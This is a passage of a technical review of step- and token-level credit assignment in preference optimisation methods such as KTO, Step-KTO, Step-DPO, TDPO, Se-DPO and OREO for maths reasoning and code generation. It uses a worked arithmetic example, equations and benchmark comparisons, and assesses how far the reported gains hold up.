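Giving a whole computer program one label can also penalise the parts that work. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) show a failing program that differs from a working one in a single line. Three of its four functions pass their own tests, but KTO penalises all four when the program gets one label.

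Pairing can remove part of the problem. If the chosen response in a DPO pair opens with exactly the same two steps as the rejected one, their log-probabilities cancel in the margin and the steps contribute nothing to the gradient. In KTO, the updates to a shared opening nearly cancel if the good and bad responses have similar weights. But steps 4 and 5 come after the two solutions diverge, so training still pushes their probability down.

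Now suppose the model makes a second mistake and writes 14 × 3 = 48. The last step becomes 48 − 20 = 28, which is the right answer. A program that checks only the answer marks the solution good, and training makes both false calculations more likely. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) points out that a correct outcome can come from sound reasoning throughout or from an error followed by a recovery.

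Adding several scores into one total for a response can also hide a mistake. According to *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), when all tokens share that total, credit from other rewards can outweigh the penalty for an error.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had a language model look for the first mistake in each of its MATH500 solutions that reached the right answer. It found a mistake in 27.3% of them. Three rounds of KTO, with labels based only on the final answer, lowered this share to 21.1% and raised accuracy from 53.4% to 60.6%. If these figures describe the same solutions, the share of problems with a right answer and no detected mistake rose from about 39% to 48%. Labels for whole responses thus improved the reasoning as well as the answers, but about a fifth of the correct solutions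 still contained a mistake. Adding labels for single steps lowered that share only slightly, to 19.9%.

Correct answers are less likely to have sound reasoning behind them when the problems are harder. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models answered 117 of 146 olympiad-style problems correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

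*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH500. It used different models and a different judge from Lin and colleagues, and the result probably depends a great deal on what counts as a mistake. In the same paper, when models had to say which of two responses was better, they chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation between 26% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. A model can easily be right by luck when there are only two options.

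Nechnech and colleagues collected programs from three models as training data. Each set included between 1,194 and 1,428 programs that passed the full test suite even though at least one of their functions failed its own tests. Some of these functions may fail only on inputs that the full program never gives them, so some of the programs may not have passed by luck.

The kinds of mistakes a model makes depend on what it is rewarded for. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning cut these jumps from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions became more detailed. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models rewarded only for the outcome made mistakes in derivations and arithmetic, while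 those rewarded only for the process often contradicted themselves.

A lucky success causes a labelling problem as well as a credit problem. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) isolated the labelling problem in a model that answers questions by searching documents. The model was trained twice with DPO on pairs of alternative steps. In the first run, only the score of the final answer decided which step was better, so a flawed search that happened to succeed could not be rejected. In the second, a model that judges steps also contributed to the decision. Averaged over five benchmarks, the first run produced a model that answered 32.7% of questions exactly, compared with 34.5% for the second. Both runs compared single steps, so the gap comes from the labels and not from how finely the method divides a response.

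### Other problems that look like poor credit assignment

DPO often makes the chosen response less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large drops in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses on test data. One possible explanation is that rejected responses contain correct steps, and lowering the probability of those steps could also lower the probability of similar steps in the chosen responses.

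However, the preferred answer also became much less likely in Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments, where each answer was a single token. A one-token answer has no correct part that could be penalised for a mistake elsewhere in it.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why some decline in the chosen responses' log-ratio is to be expected. Once the policy has changed, the reference model's own responses must have a negative log-ratio on average. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. If it has learned to produce responses like the chosen ones, their average log-ratio must fall, however well training assigns credit.

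Poor results on reasoning tasks have several other possible causes. DPO cannot use a solution that isn't paired with a better or worse one. Rewards may be sparse because nearly every attempt fails, which leaves few successes to learn from. The data may also be off-policy, meaning they come from another model or an older version of the policy, so training lowers the probability of mistakes the current policy would not make.

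*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoided all three problems. It used GRPO, which needs no pairs and gives every token in an answer the same coefficient. Small models wrote eight new answers to each mathematics question, and the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. They then made one update per question, restarting from the same model each time, and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. The gains were smallest for questions whose wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

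When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong answers, the right answers usually gained much more probability. But average test performance fell by 1.3%, so the penalties were useful overall. Reducing them only on the tokens that most held back the right answers worked better. This is good evidence of a credit-assignment failure, because the data and labels were sound and the improvement came from changing where the penalty applied.

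Long tasks make such failures more serious. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examined searches that each received a single reward. In one case, a failed search and a successful one were almost identical in the model's internal representations, yet training pushed their tokens in opposite directions. In another, the failed search began with improbable text and drifted into a long stretch of nonsense, so its many tokens dominated the update.

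A model may also find the right answer while reasoning and then discard it, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *MR-ALIGN* when models answered factual questions wrongly. Labelling the whole response "bad" then penalises the passage that contained the right answer. The researchers kept KTO's examples and labels but gave more weight to the kinds of reasoning typical of good or bad responses. Accuracy on science questions rose from KTO's 69.3% to 70.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 66.5% to 71.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Other language models had classified the passages, so the weighted version also used information that KTO did not.

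A lack of paired data cannot be the whole explanation for DPO's weak results on reasoning. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested a variant of OREO, their method for assigning credit within a response. The variant needs no pairs but still gives each response a single judgement, using direct reward optimisation's squared loss with an added KL penalty. It did worse on mathematics problems than the versions that assign credit to tokens or to steps, which performed about equally well. Ordinary KTO, which also needs no pairs, scored 48.3% on MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 49.2% for DPO.

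*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) separates the problem of assigning credit to individual steps from the problem of rewarding lucky answers. It trained reward models on the same mathematics solutions with three kinds of label: a large model's judgement of each step, the same model's judgement of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Judgements of the whole solution worked better than the answer check, which accepts faulty reasoning if the answer is right. Judgements of each step worked better still, whatever the amount of data.

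Yet *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is not inherently harder statistically than learning from feedback on each step, if the data cover the possible steps well enough. When many solutions share a step and differ elsewhere, their outcomes together show whether that step helps. This is compatible with the earlier result, because real datasets may contain too few such solutions.

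### Can DPO learn token-level values anyway?

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper argues that DPO can assign credit even though its labels cover whole responses. It treats each token as a separate decision. Let $V^*_t$ be the value of the first $t$ tokens, calculated like the value of a prompt in direct reward optimisation, but over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. For the best policy, and with a reward only at the end, every token before the last satisfies

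$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V^*_t - V^*_{t-1}$$

For the last token, the reward replaces $V^*_t$. Each token's scaled log-ratio is thus the change that token makes to the expected result. Summing these changes over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so its value cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

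Return to the baker's profit of $22. Suppose that the reference model solves 60% of its attempts at the problem, that correct first and second steps raise this to 65% and 70%, and that it never recovers from the mistake in the third. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a beta of 0.1, the best policy has these log-ratios:

| Step | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Log-ratio under the best policy | Equal split of the same total |
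|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | +0.08 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 70% | +0.07 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0% | −9.64 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | −1.9 |

The best policy assigns the whole penalty to the third step. But both columns of log-ratios add up to about −9.5, so they give the same loss on this response. The equal split would leave "6 × 12 = 72" with only 15% of its reference probability. Only other responses, such as successful solutions with the same first two steps, can rule out the equal split.

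The argument therefore describes the policy that training should reach with enough varied data, not what each update does. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for the sum of the token rewards, and that the compared responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. Even if these assumptions hold, the log-ratios do not show which token a rater disliked, because many ways of dividing a reward among tokens lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

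Rafailov and colleagues tested credit assignment only by example. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO assigned low implicit rewards to the altered words, while the rewards for the other words stayed much the same. They call this result promising but say it needs larger studies.

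Later examples are less clear. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair in which DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across tokens, though several wrong tokens did score lower. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) found that the set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed considerably during training, so rewards measured early can be misleading. The rewards also varied most where the reference model was unsure of the next token.

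Reward models trained on labels for whole responses have had some success at scoring individual steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models with log-ratios as the reward, then calculated a score for each step. Adding step labels brought no further improvement, but this does not show that the scores locate mistakes accurately.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 72.1 on school mathematics and 26.7 on the hardest olympiad problems, with an average of 43.2 over four sets. Each model's threshold for marking a step wrong was chosen using the school problems, which favours the school score. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports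 averages of 23.2 or 27.8 for a DPO-trained reward model, depending on how the steps were scored. Models trained with DPO therefore learn something about individual steps, but they locate mistakes poorly on hard problems.

Part of the weakness may come from using the policy itself to evaluate steps. Wang and colleagues' OREO trains a separate value function, which they compared with the log-ratios of the policy from the same run. When a solution wrongly stated that "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80", the value function's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the log-ratios changed much less. On a harder problem, only the value function gave the correct step the higher score. They suggest this is because the policy scores all possible next tokens from one internal state, computed before any of those tokens is processed, whereas a value function processes the new step before scoring it.

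## How do later methods give credit to steps and tokens?

A training method needs information about the parts of a response to treat them differently. A judge or a program can label each part. Developers can build pairs of responses that differ at a single step, or weight tokens by an estimate of their importance. A separate value function can also learn from final outcomes how promising each partial response is.

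### Step-KTO: a label for each step

Lin and colleagues keep KTO's loss for the whole response and add a second KTO loss for single steps. A program compares the final answer with the known one, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges each intermediate step with a reference solution to hand. Let $h_k$ be the log-ratio of step $k$, given the prompt and the steps before it. The value of the step is

$$v_k = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_k - z_{\text{step}}]\big) & \text{if the step is correct} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_{\text{step}} - h_k]\big) & \text{if the step is wrong} \end{cases}$$

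and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_k - v_k\big]$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the weight for the step's label. The step term has its own reference point $z_{\text{step}}$ and can have its own beta and weights.

In the baker's five-step solution, the third step contains the mistake, and a judge that scores each step separately might accept the other four. Before training, KTO's coefficient is 0.025 at a beta of 0.1, so the "bad" label on the whole solution gives every token −0.025. If the code adds up the step losses, each token in the correct steps also gets +0.025, and each token in the third step gets another −0.025. The total is then zero for tokens in the correct steps and −0.05 for those in the third.

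However, Lin and colleagues write the step term as an average, which divides each step's push by five. The correct steps then get −0.020 and the mistake −0.030, so training still pushes the correct steps down. This problem eases as training goes on, because the whole response reaches the flat part of KTO's curve before any single step does. For example, with reference points of zero and a log-ratio of −8 for each step, the response's log-ratio is −40. Its coefficient has shrunk to −0.0018, while a correct step's own label contributes +0.0043.

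The experiments used competition and school problems from the NuminaMath collection. In each round the current model wrote eight solutions to every problem. Lin and colleagues dropped the problems it always solved and added the reference solution for those it never solved. The 8-billion-parameter model went through three rounds and the larger ones through one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

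| Starting model | Test | Before | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AMC 2023, 40 problems | 35.0 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024, 30 problems | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMC 2023, 40 problems | 57.5 | 60.0 | 70.0 |

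Step-KTO and KTO were compared under fairly similar conditions. Both had the same limit on examples per problem, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, although that rate is a fifth of the one KTO's inventors recommend. No single difference in scores is convincing. Step-KTO's 2.6-point lead on MATH500 is 13 problems out of 500, and the 8-billion-parameter model's AMC score fell from 35.0% to 22.5% in the first round before rising to 47.5% in the third. But a small real gain is likely, because Step-KTO led in eight of the nine combinations of model and test and tied in the other.

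### Unit tests for single functions

In mathematics, another model usually labels each step. For computer programs, Nechnech and colleagues use a test instead. They treat each function in a program as a step and, as in Step-KTO, add a term for these steps to KTO's loss for the whole program.

To prepare the data, a 32-billion-parameter coding model rewrites a known solution as several functions and writes unit tests for each. The model to be trained then receives the outline without the function bodies and fills it in eight times. The pipeline labels a function from these attempts by inserting it into the reference program and running the tests, so mistakes elsewhere in the attempt don't make it fail. Functions without a valid test contribute nothing to the step term, and training uses ordinary KTO for programs with fewer than two labelled functions.

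Nechnech and colleagues trained the KTO baseline on the same programs without the function labels. DPO used pairs from the same candidates, so it could not use unpaired programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | KTO | Function-level KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
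| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

Nechnech and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements over KTO of up to 11.5%, but in absolute terms they are about a point or less. The 11.5% gain is one extra task out of the 148 in BigCodeBench Hard. The gain does seem repeatable, because the 3-billion-parameter model beat KTO on both benchmarks with each of three random seeds, by 1.5 and 1.4 points on average. On five other benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

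The function labels locate faults. When the researchers replaced the functions marked as failing with reference versions, 74.9% of the broken programs passed their full tests. Replacing the same number of functions chosen at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as passing repaired 1.2%.

Even with good labels, training on the function term alone scored 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, below KTO's 11.5%. The gain also depended on labels that conflicted with the result for the whole program, such as a failing function in a program that passed. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored these conflicts, the score fell back to 11.5%. The function labels apparently helped by correcting cases where the outcome alone would have rewarded a failing function or penalised a working one.

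### MR-ALIGN: weights for kinds of reasoning

Judging whether a step is correct is hard when a model is recalling facts, so in MR-ALIGN, Wang and colleagues instead label each passage by the kind of reasoning it contains, using 15 categories such as retrieval, comparison, backtracking and self-verification. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model assign the categories, and GPT-5 decides unclear cases.

The training examples come from questions that Qwen3-8B answers both with and without a reasoning passage. A response counts as good if reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as bad if it did the reverse. This gave 4,830 good and 2,143 bad examples. Wang and colleagues then estimate how often each category follows each other category in the good responses, in the bad ones, and in all of them together. For a passage in category $b$ that follows one in category $a$, every token gets the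 weight

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{P^{\pm}(b \mid a)}{P(b \mid a)},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

where $P^{\pm}$ comes from the good or the bad set, whichever contains the response. If self-verification follows retrieval 30% of the time in good responses and 24% overall, the weight is 1.25. The weighted sum of token log-ratios replaces the ordinary log-ratio in KTO's loss, and tokens in the final answer keep a weight of 1.

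MR-ALIGN's weights are always positive, so training still lowers the probability of every token in a bad response, including any passage that contains the right answer. The weights only change how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each passage, so MR-ALIGN, unlike Step-KTO, cannot reward a good step in a bad response.

On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, MR-ALIGN scored 37.3% to KTO's 35.5% with Qwen3-8B, and 31.0% to KTO's 29.2% with Qwen3-4B. Part of MR-ALIGN's advantage arises because KTO performed poorly in these experiments. On science questions, KTO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.9 points, and MR-ALIGN improved on the untrained model by only 2.6 points. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, MR-ALIGN scored 39.6% on the same questions and KTO 28.5%, but plain supervised fine-tuning scored 36.1%.

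### Step-DPO: pairs that differ at the first mistake

A preference pair can locate a mistake if its two responses are identical up to that point. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply the DPO loss to the next step alone. With $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps so far, $s_w$ for a correct next step and $s_l$ for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

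Each pair starts from a solution with a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, and the model then continues several times from the last correct step. When a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the preferred step $s_w$. A continuation can reach the right answer even if its first step is wrong, so some pairs need another check.

For the baker's problem, the first two steps become part of the prompt. The rejected step is "64 ÷ 4 = 14" and the chosen step is "64 ÷ 4 = 16". The shared text "64 ÷ 4 =" cancels as well, so only the probabilities of the two final numbers affect the loss. The correct arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 does not enter the loss.

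Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with DPO on 5,000 examples each, using Qwen2 models that they had already fine-tuned on mathematics. On the MATH test set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before preference training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% before preference training, 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. Each Step-DPO example took more work to produce, because somebody had to find the mistake and a model had to correct it. With 5,000 test problems, the 1.6-point lead at 72 billion parameters is more persuasive than the 0.8-point lead at 7 billion.

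The chosen steps worked best when the model itself generated them. With corrections written by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1%. The model initially gives GPT-4's text a low probability, which Lai and colleagues argue is hard to raise through training.

Later methods changed which steps enter the loss. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives every step a reward from an automatically trained model, whereas Step-DPO uses only the first mistake. *GPO* (2025) concentrates DPO on critical steps, and it beat plain DPO by between 1 and 7 percentage points on seven tests. The largest gain, from 20.0% to 26.7%, would be two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

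*GPO* also links step pairs to reinforcement learning. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the expected reward when the reference model finishes the solution. According to the paper's theorem, if advantages determine the preferences, the best policy under step-level DPO is the same as the result of imitating the reference model's steps, with each step weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is its advantage. In the baker's problem, the first step raises the chance of success from 60% to 65%, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its weight is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. The mistake lowers the chance from 70% to zero, so its weight is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.001.

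This result assumes that choices between steps follow the Bradley-Terry model, with advantages as the rewards. Step-DPO's labels don't follow this model, because the correct step always wins. With unlimited training, the margin would therefore grow without limit, as it does for any DPO pair on which all raters agree.

### Token-level DPO and weighted tokens

Token-level DPO (TDPO) has a misleading name, since it neither collects nor estimates a judgement for each token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, control drift at each token instead. At every position in a response, they calculate the KL divergence from the policy's next-token distribution to the reference model's, with the average taken over the reference model's choices. Let $D(y)$ be the sum of these divergences over the response $y$, and $m$ the usual scaled margin of DPO. The recommended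 version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(m - \alpha\beta\,\big(D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}[D(y_w)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the term as a constant. The extra term discourages the policy from drifting along the rejected response, where Zeng and colleagues found that DPO drifts fastest.

Suppose the scaled margin is 0.3, as in the running example, and the divergences add up to 6 along the rejected response and 2 along the chosen one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, TDPO subtracts 0.2 from the margin, which raises the pair's weight from DPO's 0.426 to 0.475. The gradient also pulls the policy back at the positions where it has drifted, which may not contain the mistake.

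Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH with TDPO and with DPO, using the same reference model for both. TDPO ranked 67.3% of test pairs in the same order as the labels, against 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. *TGDPO* (2025) later tested TDPO on newer chat models and found its performance very close to DPO's.

*TGDPO* itself uses an existing token-level reward, for example from an earlier DPO model, to guide DPO. Se-DPO, from Zhao and colleagues, calculates the weights during training:

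$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_t c_t^w\,\hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\,\hat r_t^l\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward of one token. A small network sets the weight $c_t$ from the size of that reward and from how uncertain the reference model was at that position. The weights in each response must average 1, because otherwise the network could change the loss just by scaling all of them.

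The network can still lower the loss while the policy stays the same. If a chosen response has two tokens with implicit rewards of +0.3 and −0.1, equal weights of 1 give a total of 0.2, but weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.4. This widens the margin whether or not the first token made the response better.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote and the reward model ArmoRM ranked.

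| Method | AlpacaEval 2, % won | Arena-Hard, % won | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| *TGDPO* | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO with fixed weights | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO has the highest win rates but the lowest MT-Bench score, a full point below the untrained model. Its MT-Bench score was also low when another model ranked the responses, at 7.4 against DPO's 8.0. Judge models award all three scores, so one score probably reflects something other than quality. The AlpacaEval win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers could explain part of the gain. On two smaller models, Se-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 and 4.6 points, without the same drop on MT-Bench.

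### OREO: learning the value of partial responses

Offline reasoning optimisation (OREO) trains a policy and a value function on individual solutions marked right or wrong, so it needs no preference pairs or step labels. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, are a different group from the one behind MR-ALIGN.

The equation behind direct reward optimisation, which covers whole responses, also holds from any later point in the response. Let $\rho_i$ be the log-ratio of token $i$, and $V_t$ the value after $t$ tokens, so that $V_0$ is the value of the prompt. With a reward $r$ only at the end,

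$$r - V_t = \beta\sum_{i > t}\rho_i \qquad \text{for every } t$$

Setting $t$ to zero gives back the equation for whole responses, with beta in place of tau. OREO penalises the squared difference between the two sides at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r - V_{t-1} - \beta\rho_t - \mathrm{sg}\Big[\beta\sum_{i>t}\rho_i\Big]\right)^2 + \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$$

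The last term is a KL penalty averaged over the positions. The value function has its own loss, which uses the same squared differences without the penalty. Because the policy loss treats later tokens as constants, each token receives a gradient only from its own residual. Otherwise, the last tokens would also receive gradients from the residuals at every earlier position.

For the baker's solution, a loss on whole responses cannot rule out the equal split of about −1.9 for each step. The table shows what the extra equations add by applying OREO's equation to that split, treating each step as a unit and using a beta of 0.1 and exact values. The reward is 0 because the solution is wrong.

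| Step | Value before the step | Log-ratios from this step to the end | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −7.6 | −0.20 |
| 3 (the mistake) | 0.96 | −5.7 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.8 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.9 | +0.19 |

Direct reward optimisation uses only the first row, where the residual is zero, so it would not change the equal split. OREO lowers the probability of the mistake and raises the probabilities of the two later steps. At first it also lowers the probability of the second step, although that step is correct. Once the log-ratio of the mistake has fallen far enough to account for the failure, the residuals of the first two steps turn positive and their probabilities recover.

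All this depends on accurate values. If the value function stayed at 0.96 despite the mistake, the residuals for steps 4 and 5 would be −0.58 and −0.77, and OREO would penalise correct arithmetic. Partial failures are likely, as in the example about Betty's money, where the value fell only by about half. Wang and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why using whole steps as units worked slightly better on GSM8K than using tokens, since noise from the value function then enters at fewer points.

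For the main experiments, the models answered the training problems of GSM8K and MATH several times each. All methods learned from these answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Further training on right answers only | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
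| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO leads everywhere by at least 2 points, but the methods ran with very different settings. KTO's learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-8}$ on the smaller model and $10^{-7}$ on the larger one, a hundredth and a fiftieth of what its inventors recommend. OREO's policy used $5 \times 10^{-6}$. KTO scored within a point of supervised fine-tuning, as one would expect if it had hardly changed the model. OREO's lead over DPO is better evidence because DPO's rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is normal. OREO also beat its own version for whole responses. This is the most useful comparison because in it the researchers tried three strengths of the KL penalty and kept the best.

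OREO also outperformed DPO when a model had to take actions. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar homes after training with OREO and 69.4% after training with DPO. Wang and colleagues did not test KTO on ALFWorld.

The value function takes memory and computation during training, but it can also guide generation afterwards. The model can generate several possible next steps, keep the ones with the highest values and continue from those. Keeping seven candidates at a time raised accuracy on a subset of MATH by 17.9% relative to ordinary generation.

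### What step labels cost and how often they are wrong

Judging every step takes more work than checking one answer. For a 3-billion-parameter model, Nechnech and colleagues used about 78 GPU-hours to prepare the data: 24 to split solutions into functions, 43 to write tests and 11 to generate candidates. Other models can reuse the functions and tests. But they had to leave out many problems, because only 44% of the rewritten solutions from TACO, the harder of their two sources, still passed the original tests.

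Another way to label a step is to let the model finish the solution many times from that point. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trained Step-DPO as a baseline, used at least eight completions for each step. If its 3,600 solutions averaged five steps, it needed at least 144,000 completions. Eight may be too few for hard problems. If the model succeeds from a correct step 5% of the time, all eight completions fail in 66% of cases, and the correct step looks wrong. Step-DPO has a similar difficulty because it needs at least one successful continuation. When Lin and colleagues reproduced it, they dropped every question the model could not solve in eight attempts, which removed the hardest problems from training.

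Asking a language model is cheaper, but its errors can be one-sided. Nechnech and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini predict whether functions would pass their tests. It was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. Passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1 in their training data, so at these accuracy rates, more than half of the functions the model marks as failing would pass.

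In KTO, random label errors at a rate of $\varepsilon$ multiply the weight of an example by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With 47.8% of passing functions marked as failing, the weight of correct functions shrinks to about 4% of its normal value, while failing functions keep 88%. The function term then penalises failing functions but barely rewards correct ones. When the researchers trained on the judge's labels, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell by about a quarter, to below that of ordinary KTO.

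This result shows that labels can be worse than none even when overall agreement is 73%, though it does not apply directly to Step-KTO, whose judge was a different model with access to a reference solution. Unit tests also miss errors. One of the retained tests, for a function that matches left and right shoes, used only an empty list, so a wrong function passed. In a broader check, the tests caught 92.6% of deliberately introduced faults.

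### Online training from checkable answers

All the methods above can learn from a fixed dataset. If a program can check the answers, developers can instead use online reinforcement learning, which solves part of the credit problem without any labels for steps. Suppose the model answers the baker's problem eight times and is right five times. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so before any rescaling a right answer gets +0.375 and a wrong one gets −0.625. If all eight answers open with the same first step, the scores for that step add up to zero. A mistake that occurs only in wrong answers is penalised, but so is the correct arithmetic that follows it.

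Giving credit to individual steps or tokens could therefore still help in online training, though perhaps less than it does offline. PPO and GRPO offer a rough comparison, because PPO learns values for partial responses and GRPO does not. In Brantley and colleagues' experiments, neither method did better at both model sizes. However, Deng and colleagues improved GRPO by reducing the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers.

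Step-level training can also follow reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to DeepSeekMath-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained that way, and raised its MATH score from 51.7% to 53.2%. They did not test whether more reinforcement learning would have raised the score as much. Their own fine-tuned version of the base model reached 54.1% with Step-DPO and no reinforcement learning.

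The results from 2026 are inconclusive. Nechnech et al. and Zhao et al. compared their methods with other offline methods, so their methods, which outperformed KTO and DPO, may not outperform online training on the same budget. The 2026 study *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which did use checkable answers, found that rewarding only the process reduced one kind of error but increased another.

The offline and online approaches are converging. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, groups OREO with the method of Brantley and colleagues, which estimates values in advance and then trains on new answers. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach with step pairs. It divides reasoning into a short description of each step and the step's detailed content, and applies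 Step-DPO to both. The current policies generate new pairs in every round, so training corrects mistakes the model still makes.
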